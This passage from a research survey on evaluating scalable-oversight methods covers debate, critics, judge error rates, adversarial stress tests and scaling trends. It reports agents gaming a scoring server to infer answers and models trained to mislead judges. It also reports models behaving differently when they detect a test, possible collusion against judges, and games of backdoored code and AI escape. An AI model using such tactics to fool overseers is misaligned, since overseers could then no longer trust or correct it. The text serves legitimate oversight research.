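With a test of 1,000 questions and a 20-point gap, one extra correct prediction raises the PGR by 0.005. If the server reports the score precisely, an agent can use that change to work out the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks before they ran the agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that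 used them.

Repeated scoring on the same test can raise a method's score even without cheating, so 0.97 is probably higher than the winning method would score on new data from the same source. The tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust each method's settings but not its design. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on programming.

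The researchers then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the larger model's preferences was too simple, so this one attempt doesn't show that the methods fail on large models.

An ordinary test on unfamiliar data would not have caught all the tricks, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on a separate, harder test set. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on entirely new data sets. The strong model in this experiment also had no reason to mislead its supervisor, so a PGR near 1 shows that the model learned well from poor labels, but not whether the supervisor could have caught it lying.

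### Which scores to report together

The right combination depends on what the team wants to claim.

| Claim | Scores | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives better verdicts with this protocol. | Judge accuracy, false acceptance and false rejection. Brier score if the judge gives probabilities. | What a judge would score by accepting every answer |
| The protocol helps on several sets with different shares of correct answers. | Macro-F1, false acceptance and false rejection | The share of correct answers in each set |
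| The verdicts would reward a model for telling the truth. | ASD in the version that matches the reward, and false acceptance | The share of questions on which the false answer earns more |
| Training on the verdicts made the model better. | The model's accuracy throughout training, and PGR if a weak supervisor trained it | The three scores behind the PGR, and results on a new data set |

For claims about training, a single measurement of the judge's error rates is not enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. They cite a checker that accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weaker models but 83% of those from stronger ones, although the checker had not changed.

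If a paper has room for only three numbers about a judge's verdicts, it should report the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and the share of judged answers that were correct. Readers can calculate accuracy, macro-F1 and *J* from these numbers, but can't recover them from accuracy alone.

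## How hard the model tries to persuade

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers from a model that is only trying to help. This false acceptance rate covers only honest mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the judge would accept wrong answers from a model that has learned which ones this judge tends to accept.

An experiment may not test an oversight method if the model doesn't try hard to persuade the judge. If an experimenter tells the model to argue that 1,007 is prime, it might list the small primes that don't divide 1,007 and then admit that 19 × 53 = 1,007. The judge rejects the answer, and the experimenter counts this as a success for the method, even though the model itself revealed the factors.

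In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. When people say they want to argue for a claim, we can usually assume that they believe it, but Bowman didn't want an oversight method to rely on that assumption for language models.

### Three levels of effort

| Effort | What the experimenter does | What the test can miss |
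|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model to argue for an answer. | The model may argue half-heartedly, and it has no experience of this judge. |
| Best of several drafts | Has the model write several arguments and keeps the one that most convinces the judge. | Arguments that the model would rarely write without training. |
| Training | Rewards the model for convincing the judge, over many questions. | Whatever the model would have learned if training had gone on longer. |

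Prompting and picking the best draft both leave the model unchanged, so experiments that use them are inference-only. Picking the best draft still puts real pressure on the judge. Suppose a model writes *N* drafts, and we rank them from 1 for the least convincing to *N* for the most convincing. If we draw *n* of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best, the chance of ending up with the draft of rank *r* is

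(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 10 draws from a pool of 50 drafts, the most convincing draft is selected 18% of the time, and one of the ten most convincing is selected 89% of the time. With a single draw, the most convincing draft is selected 2% of the time.

Arcadia Alignment used this calculation in 2026 to imitate debate training on 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500.

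On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that a weaker judge liked best raised the judge's approval but lowered the solutions' accuracy. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect. On the puzzles, choosing by the judge's preference raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critique.

But choosing among drafts can't produce an argument that none of them contains. If a misleading tactic appears in one draft in 1,000, 16 drafts will include it only about 1.6% of the time. Training can make the tactic common, because each time it succeeds, the model becomes more likely to use it on every later question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect habits that a model carries from one question to another.

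### What the theory of debate promises

The original argument for debate, by Irving and colleagues, is about what happens at the end of training. Suppose one debater defends a false answer, and its argument has a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can check. An opponent who points out the flaw will win, so training discourages the false answer. Eventually the debaters reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by arguing differently, and both should then be giving true answers. This assumes that each debater comes close to the best possible reply and that the rewards reflect the rules of the game.

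Earlier in training, the opponent may not have learned to look for the flaw. A debater who argues that 1,007 is not prime but never tries dividing it by 19 may lose to one who lists smaller primes that don't divide it. Neither such a loss nor a win against an opponent that barely tries shows whether the theory is right.

A steady win rate does not show that training has settled, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. In their 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each side against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The model got better at defending its solutions until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the two sides cycling through the same strategies, but they only compared versions up to 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed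 a slower cycle.

Training can also lead to a bad outcome, as in the runs without a word limit, where the critic soon dominated.

An inference-only experiment can still show whether a judge's verdicts would reward the right answers among those a model gives today. Elasky and colleagues asked this question about debate. Such an experiment can also reveal a weakness using little compute. If a prompted model already persuades the judge to accept 30% of its wrong answers, a model trained to do this should succeed at least as often. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the judge is hard to mislead, because training could raise it. An inference-only experiment also can't test an argument that depends on training, such as Roger's case for open consultancy.

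### Training debaters on stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's and was rewarded according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. While the debaters trained, the judge, another version of Claude 2, was trained on the correct answers.

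Bowman reported that the debaters became more persuasive, gaining about 100 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. A debater with a 100-point advantage should win about 64% of the time. Training and picking the best draft each raised the rating, and the two gains added up.

The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions also rose:

| Training steps | Judge who read the debates | Judge who saw only the questions and answers |
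|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures don't show that training the debaters helped. Each figure for the debate judge averages over all the debaters, trained and untrained, so the 4.6-point rise reflects the judge's own training. When Radhakrishnan kept the judge fixed and compared debaters of different strengths, stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy.

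In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separated the two effects by fixing the judge before training the debaters. The debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from both. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The training rewards didn't use the correct answers.

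The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version trained only on transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). The fully trained debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

The researchers trained a consultant in the same way, but without an opponent. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards, while the judge's accuracy hardly changed. In assigned consultancy, this means that the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers both rose by about 14 points.

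The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge better than the consultants' did. The researchers measured how often different versions of the model won with the judge used in training and with an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between the two win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what convinces one particular judge. An experimenter can run the same check on any trained model by keeping a second judge out of training.

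The 4-point gain is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on one kind of task, where the judge can't see the text. The researchers acknowledge that stronger debaters might find ways to confuse the judge that this model didn't find.

### Training critics in 2026

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how much training can change a critic. One prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both prompts, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. An inference-only test with the honest prompt would have measured behaviour that the critic lost during training.

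They also told the model to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as without this instruction. With a weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead too. The solutions reached a similar peak accuracy, but the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild stress test, since a model that has learned to deceive may not stop as easily as one that was only prompted to.

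It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic provided most of the benefit. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference to the solutions' accuracy. But in preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the model.

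The tasks and models differed, and so did the pressure on the critic. A model in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks, unlike a model that chooses among existing drafts. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a stronger critic may only become useful once the model has learned to get past the fixed one. An experimenter could test this by training the same model on the same tasks, once against a fixed critic and once against a critic that also learns.

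The experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, also differed in how capable its model was at the start. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). A model with little left to learn about the task may gain less from a good critic. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is unclear what caused the different outcomes.

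### A judge with known flaws

Real judges have weaknesses that nobody has listed. In 2025, researchers avoided this problem by building artificial judges with known flaws for a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model gives a one-word clue that should point to as many of six good words as possible and to none of four bad ones. A program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one, and the true score is the number of good words it guessed.

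The judge tried to predict how well each clue would do, and its prediction determined the reward. In the three protocols compared, the judge saw the clue alone, the clue and the words the model was aiming for, or the clue, those words and a second model's objections. One flawed judge ignored two of the bad words, and another gave two of them too little weight.

They ran the training twice for each combination of judge and protocol. In one run, the reward came from the flawed judge's verdict. In the other, the model also earned a bonus when the flawed judge rated the model's clue higher than an unflawed judge would have. The table gives the true score after training.

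| Judge's flaw | What the judge saw | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores two bad words | Clue | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Ignores two bad words | Clue and target words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Ignores two bad words | Clue, target words and objections | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Gives two bad words too little weight | Clue | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Gives two bad words too little weight | Clue and target words | 2.76 | 2.38 |
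| Gives two bad words too little weight | Clue, target words and objections | 2.60 | 2.40 |

For the judge who ignored two bad words, the three protocols' scores differ by at most 0.25 without the bonus, so someone who had run only the ordinary training would have had little reason to prefer one protocol to another. With the bonus, the best and worst protocols are 1.14 apart.

Anyone relying on the judge's own score would have had almost no warning that the true score had dropped. When this judge saw only the clue, the bonus cut the true score by more than a third, from 2.78 to 1.73, but the score the judge expected fell only from 4.22 to 4.00.

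Objections protected the judge that ignored bad words by pointing out the ones it would have missed. They helped the other judge less, which still gave two of the bad words too little weight after reading an objection. A protocol therefore has to make up for the particular judge's weaknesses.

By design, each protocol in the game either fully makes up for a flaw or doesn't address it, so the results can't show how well objections would help a real judge. Each score also comes from a single training run. Only the model giving clues received the bonus, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the critic also has a reason to mislead the judge.

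### Scoring a method against a model trained to defeat it

The bonus in the Codenames experiment is one version of a more general proposal, which Radhakrishnan credits to Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. They suggest assuming that the model is already working against its overseers and testing whether the oversight method still works. A separate team trains a model to produce bad work that the method approves. The experimenter scores the method by how much bad work it approves.

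Suppose two protocols each let through 20% of an ordinary model's wrong answers. After a team trains a model against each protocol, the first lets through 30% and the second 70%. The first protocol is the better choice, although the test with the ordinary model showed no difference.

The experimenter needs to recognise bad work by some means that the method itself doesn't use. An answer key is enough for simple questions. For other work, experts can spend far longer on each answer than a routine check would allow. The experimenter can also hide information from the judge and use it to mark the verdicts. For example, a judge could assess forecasts about a past event without knowing the outcome, and the experimenter could then compare the verdicts with what happened.

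Another version doesn't require the team to know the correct answers. The team trains two copies of a model to win the judge's approval while contradicting each other. If both succeed on the same question, the judge must have approved at least one wrong answer. But if they don't both succeed, the judge may still be pushing every model towards the same mistake.

This kind of testing has several costs:

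- The team has to train a new model for each protocol, and probably again for each new strong model.
- The score depends on how skilled and persistent the team is. A weak attempt can make a poor method look safe.
- The misbehaviour in the test has to be about as hard to hide as the misbehaviour that worries the developer.
- When copies of the strong model also serve as critics, the team has to test whether they could work together against the judge. Nobody has a fully satisfactory formal test for this.

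The main advantage is that the team can test the model and task a developer plans to use, so the developer depends less on evidence from older models and easier questions.

### Weak arguments for false answers

Many experiments ask a model to defend an answer that it probably recognises as false. Developers train models to be truthful, so the model may refuse, concede the point or argue badly. The judge then looks better at spotting false answers than it would if the model tried hard to persuade it. When Kenton and colleagues asked a model for wrong answers, its early attempts often reached a final answer that its working didn't support, and sometimes revealed that the model was supposed to be wrong.

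Radhakrishnan gave debaters separate Elo ratings for defending true and false answers, which is a useful first measurement. If a debater has a much higher rating for true answers, it may be making little effort with false ones. But debate is supposed to give the truth an advantage, so the difference could also mean the method works.

Further checks can help to separate the two explanations:

1. Count how often the debater refuses, concedes or defends a different claim. Someone who doesn't know which answer it was supposed to defend can read its argument and try to identify the answer.
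2. Have skilled people argue for the same false answers, and compare how often the judge believes them. If people do much better than the model, the model's arguments were weak.
3. Train a copy of the model only to defend false answers. If its success rate rises from 25% to 45%, the original experiment understated the judge's vulnerability by at least 20 points.

For a fair comparison between debaters, each should also argue both sides of every question, since some answers are easier to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this when it compared versions of its debater.

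*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* made each debater follow a general position on the topic. This requirement can make the false side easier to defeat, for example if that side has to maintain that supersonic aircraft never existed and the judge finds this hard to believe.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is in an experiment. Exam-style questions with two given answers are unlike most ordinary work, and many prompts mention a debate and a judge. If the model argues more honestly in tests than elsewhere, the experiment will overstate how reliable its judge is.

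Recognising a test does no harm by itself. The experimenter needs to know whether it changes how hard the model tries to mislead the judge. There are several ways to find out:

- Mix transcripts from the experiment with transcripts of ordinary work, and ask the model which ones are tests. If it does no better than chance, it probably can't tell them apart, unless it is hiding what it knows.
- Search the model's private reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are informative, but their absence proves little, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.
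- Give the model the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the judge's false acceptance rates.

The most direct check is to compare results from the obvious tests and the realistic version. If the judge accepts 15% of wrong answers in the obvious tests and 30% in the realistic version, the obvious tests understate the judge's error rate on wrong answers by half. The two versions must have equally difficult questions and give the judge the same information. The comparison can still fail if the model recognises both versions as tests.

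Rewarding the model for convincing the judge may reduce the problem, because a model that holds back loses reward. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training overcame the instruction to give wrong answers. But a learned strategy is harder to overcome than a prompt, and training can't reinforce the model's most misleading arguments if it never makes them during the experiment.

### What a safety case would need

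A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that in 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. The developer would fine-tune a model through debate and then argue that the training had made it honest. Experiments would have to establish several things to support this argument.

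The developer has to show that the model became good at debate and that training came close to converging. Comparing earlier and later versions of each side is a start. Training new opponents to beat the final model would be a harder test, since they might exploit weaknesses that its usual opponent never did.

Winning also has to depend on being right. The judge may reward false claims even at a stable equilibrium, so the developer needs to measure how often wrong answers win against the best available opponent. Honest arguments must be able to succeed too. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing a fixed judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A similar model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for the verdict itself. A critic can therefore detect a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge.

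The result has to carry over to tasks that have no answer key. Bowman called this kind of transfer a big open question, and Radhakrishnan proposed an experiment to imitate it. The experimenter trains the judge on several tasks with known answers, then stops training the judge and trains the debaters on a new task. The experimenter also knows the answers to the new task but uses them only for scoring.

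Finally, the model has to stay honest in use, and the setting has to tolerate some errors. The best debate-trained model in the 2026 mathematics experiment still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. For some research work, a developer could accept that error rate if the errors were honest mistakes and someone checked the important results. If one act of sabotage could do serious harm, the safety case would need much stronger evidence about the worst answers a judge might accept.

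## Whether results hold as models get stronger

Developers will use an oversight method on newer models than those in the experiment. An experiment with one judge and one strong model shows how well the method works for that pair, but the next strong model may be harder or easier to judge. Suppose the same judge uses two methods with three generations of strong models. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

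| Method | Today's model | Next model | The one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 76% | 68% |
| B | 74% | 77% | 80% |

Method A scores 8 points higher than method B with today's model, so an experimenter who tests only that model will recommend A. A developer who plans to keep using the method should prefer B because it has the better slope. The slope is how the judge's accuracy changes as the strong model improves and the judge stays the same. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a key objective of scalable oversight is for judge accuracy to increase with AI capabilities.

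The slope could be positive or negative, because a stronger model can argue better for a true answer but can also hide its mistakes better. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research which found that larger models were better critics, but that their answers were also harder to criticise.

### Rating debaters by how often they win

To measure a slope, an experimenter needs to know how strong each debater is. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness, which is how often a judge chooses a debater's answer when the debater argues against other models. Measuring persuasiveness doesn't require an answer key. Each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides the second time.

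Elo ratings put these win rates on one scale. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Solving for the difference gives

*E*₁ − *E*₂ = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In one match, Claude 2.1, which revised its arguments after reading critiques, debated GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, chose Claude's answer 86.5% of the time. This match therefore puts Claude 323 Elo points ahead (400 × log₁₀(0.865/0.135)).

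With many debaters, a program finds the ratings that best fit all the win rates together, so not every pair has to debate. Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters with 40 matches instead of the 190 that a full tournament would need. Like Radhakrishnan, they gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for right and wrong answers, to see how much being assigned the right answer helps.

### When one judge supplies both numbers

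An Elo rating depends on the judge. On the same transcripts of that match, Claude's lead was only 227 points with Claude 2.1 as the judge and 151 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ratings also reflect the judge's biases. Khan and colleagues set a strict word limit partly because they found that debaters received higher ratings for longer arguments.

The measurement becomes circular if the judge who rates the debaters also supplies the accuracy score. Suppose an experimenter tests three debaters:

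| Debater's real ability | Rating from the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 65% |
| Medium | 100 | 75% |
| High | −50 | 60% |

The judge can't follow the most capable debater's arguments, so this debater loses many matches and gets a low rating. The judge also often chooses wrongly when two copies of this debater debate each other, for the same reason. The judge's accuracy rises by 5 points for every 50 points of rating, which makes stronger debaters seem to help, but it rises and then falls when plotted against real ability.

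The remedy is to have one judge rate the debaters and another supply the accuracy score, using different questions for each. It also helps to measure the debaters' ability without a judge, for example by counting how many problems each one solves alone.

Khan and colleagues followed part of this advice. They used 291 questions for the ratings and 400 others for accuracy, so a lucky verdict could not raise both numbers. They also repeated the analysis with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, but in each case they still calculated the ratings and the accuracy from the same judge's verdicts.

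The three judges ranked the debaters similarly. All of them gave the top three places to the GPT-4-Turbo debaters with the most drafts to choose from. But a Claude 2.1 debater with 16 drafts to choose from came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the drafts, so they probably suited its preferences best.

### A clear slope and a faint one

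After the tournament, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive debaters also gained more from defending the right answer.

In a review of the debates that human judges got wrong, the most common cause of error was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, so the slope may partly reflect that they were better at giving judges evidence from a story the judges couldn't see.

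In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. But assigned consultancy also limits how accurate a judge can be. Suppose a consultant argues for the wrong answer in 50 of 100 cases and convinces the judge in 90. Even if the judge accepts all 50 right answers, it must also accept 40 wrong ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit, because one side always wins.

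Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect for debate. They compared four models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four drafts. Each debater wrote only an opening argument. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, stronger debaters had higher ratings and made the judge more accurate. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little. Every debater did better when arguing for the truth, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating.

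Their explanation is that a judge who can't see the article depends more on what the debaters write. The QuALITY result may therefore not carry over well to other tasks. The narrower range of ratings also made any slope harder to detect.

The ratings may have been slightly inaccurate. Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they preferred arguments from related models. Using the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge gave broadly similar results.

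In the main analyses of both experiments, the judge was as capable as the best debater, apart from any text it couldn't see. The slopes therefore mostly show what happens as debaters catch up with their judge. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker judges, and stronger debaters still made them more accurate. This is some evidence about debaters that are more capable than their judge, although these judges couldn't see the story either.

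### Four games between overseers and stronger models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* varied both the overseer and the model being overseen. The researchers had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

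| Game | The overseer's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. | Both sides improve, and the overseers improve faster. | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two answers after three rounds. | The judge improves, but the debaters' success at misleading it doesn't change. | 51.7% |
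| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. | Both sides improve, and the attackers improve faster. | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. | The monitor improves, and the AI hardly changes. | 9.4% |

The researchers expected the relation between general ability and skill at a game to have three parts. A model below some level *g*₁ can't play at all, so small improvements don't help. Above *g*₁, skill rises in a straight line. Above a higher level *g*₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows. If *g* is general ability, the skill rating is

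- *E*₁ when *g* is below *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₂ when *g* is above *g*₂.

The slope *α* measures how much each point of general ability adds to skill at the game. For each game, the researchers chose between this curve and simpler versions without one or both flat parts, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The Elo formula converts the two sides' skill ratings into the overseer's chance of winning.

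The success rates in the table also assume that the overseer can work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the stages' chances of success and chose the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance. For example, three stages with an 80% chance each have a 51% chance of all succeeding, which is better than a single attempt with a 30% chance.

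The four percentages don't show which kind of oversight is safest, because the chance of success by random play differs between the games. A judge who tosses a coin in debate is right half the time, whereas players who act at random almost never win the other games. Debate seems far ahead, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as having the highest success rate, but the estimate for it is only 1.7 points better than chance.

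### What happens beyond the data

If one model is 400 points ahead of another on Chatbot Arena, voters should prefer its answers 91% of the time. The models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so its estimates for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines.

For these estimates, the researchers assumed that skill at the games keeps rising with general ability. But skill levelled off in a simpler game that they used to test the curve. In that game, two players count upwards in steps of one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their skill rose with general ability only until they discovered the perfect strategy. A line fitted to the weaker models would have predicted further improvement that was impossible.

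The slope for attackers in Backdoor Code may level off in the same way. More capable models did better because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Once almost every backdoor works, attackers can no longer improve this way, so the 10% estimate may be too pessimistic. It may be too optimistic if later models also learn to hide backdoors better.

The researchers prompted models to deceive, and they acknowledge that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test. They assumed that debaters really oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate against the judge.

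When oversight is done in stages, a mistake at one stage could make the next more likely to fail. Multiplying each stage's chances together leaves out this dependence. Winning a game against a model also doesn't make that model a trustworthy overseer for the next stage.

### Three ways to widen the gap

An experimenter can make oversight harder by using a stronger debater, a weaker judge or a harder question. The earlier example, in which a debater proves that 1,007 is not prime by factoring it as 19 × 53, shows how much these three changes differ.

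| Change | What happens in the example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger debater | The debater finds the factors of a much larger number, and the judge can still multiply them. | Whether the judge can keep up with better arguments, both true and false |
| Weaker judge | The judge can't multiply, so the factors are no help. | How much skill the method requires of a judge |
| Harder question | The number is so large that neither debater finds a factor. | Whether the strong model has anything useful to tell the judge |

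Khan and colleagues ran into the last problem when they tried debate on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive argument. A poor score there doesn't show that the judge would fail with a debater who understood the subject.

The same gap in general ability between a judge and debaters can affect the judge's accuracy differently, depending on whose ability changed. Suppose a judge's skill at debate rises by half a point for every point of general ability, while the debaters' skill at misleading it stays constant, roughly as in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Suppose also that when the judge and debaters are equally able, the judge has a 100-point lead in skill and is right 64% of the time. If a 200-point gap opens because the debaters become more able, the judge is still right 64% of the time. If the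 same gap opens because the judge becomes less able, the judge loses its lead and is right 50% of the time.

The easiest way to simulate a stronger future model is to use a weaker judge, because the experimenter can reuse the same transcripts. But those transcripts can't contain the arguments that a stronger model would invent.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent experiments have mostly varied the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* kept GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models and compared judges of three strengths. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

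The researchers suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can learn from the conflict. A weak judge may also benefit because it can simply accept the answer that the two models agree on. The result shows that the choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two methods, but it comes from one pair of strong models and doesn't show what would happen if those models improved.

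In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debater was always Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers think the capability gap between debater and judge was largest for people and small open models, and smallest for the commercial models. Debate made people more accurate but made Gemma-3-4B much less accurate. If they are right about the gaps, the size of the gap alone did not determine the outcome. Extrapolating from small models to people would have given the wrong prediction.

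The 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues come closer to measuring how results change as the strong model improves, because the judge stayed fixed while that model learned. Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose and then fell, so a linear extrapolation from the early results would have wrongly predicted a continued rise. Adding a critic prevented the fall, but the researchers think that models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

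They also warn against extending their results too far. Their judge and strong model had similar designs and training data, and the gap between people and a superhuman model may lead to different kinds of failure.

### Measuring a slope

An experimenter can avoid several of these problems by keeping the judge, questions and protocol fixed and changing only the strong model. Some of the strong models should be clearly more capable than the judge. There should also be enough of them to show whether the trend in results bends, which takes at least three because a straight line fits any two points.

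The score must also not rise just because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, as it would for a judge who accepts every answer. The experimenter can avoid this by assigning the model's answers. If the model chooses its own answers, the experimenter can track how often the judge accepts right answers and wrong answers separately, and check whether the mix of questions in each group changes as the model gets stronger.

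Before extending a trend to future models, the experimenter can test it on existing ones. They fit the trend without the strongest model, use it to predict the judge's accuracy with that model, and compare the prediction with the result. If the trend predicts 82% and the judge scores 74%, on enough questions that chance can't explain the difference, the trend has already failed to predict results one model ahead.

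## Prompts, answer order, cost and sample size

Suppose judges score 80% with debate and 75% with open consultancy. Debate may have helped them, but the 5-point difference could also be due to chance, or it could have appeared because the right answer came first more often in the debates, the debates were longer, or the experimenter spent more time improving the debate prompt.

### Answer order

Many judges favour the answer they read first, or the one they read last. Suppose a judge who reads debates picks the first answer on 20% of questions regardless of the arguments, and is right on 80% of the rest. If the experimenter always puts the right answer first, the judge scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. If the right answer always comes second, the score is 64%, and if each order occurs half the time, it is 74%. Suppose the same judge, working alone, doesn't have this habit and scores 80%. Debate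 then looks 4 points better than no help when the right answer always comes first, but 6 points worse when the order is balanced. The balanced comparison is the fair one, because a real overseer can't arrange for the right answer to come first.

In the runs where Khan and colleagues used a single answer order, the right answer always came first, as they told Kenton and colleagues. Khan and colleagues recommend showing the answers to every question in both orders, which doubles the amount of judging.

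*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured the effect of argument order on 20 model judges. Each judge read arguments for both sides of appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed, then read them again with the parties in reverse order. The swap changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Only eight judges consistently favoured one position. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, changed 58% of its verdicts but chose the first party 51% of the time, so counting first-party wins would not have revealed its sensitivity to order. Some of these changes were random, since the model gave its usual verdict only 72% of the time when it read no arguments.

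Stronger models tend to show less position bias, but not always. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 model judges' rates of choosing the first answer were from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which reason at length show almost no position bias on multiple-choice and multi-document tasks. However, *Tampered ML* (2026) found a visible order effect in Opus 4.6 when it had to choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. Oversight experiments are especially vulnerable to position bias because they use weak judges.

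People are sensitive to order too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some of the 22-point difference may be because the stories differed in difficulty. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from the effect of difficulty.

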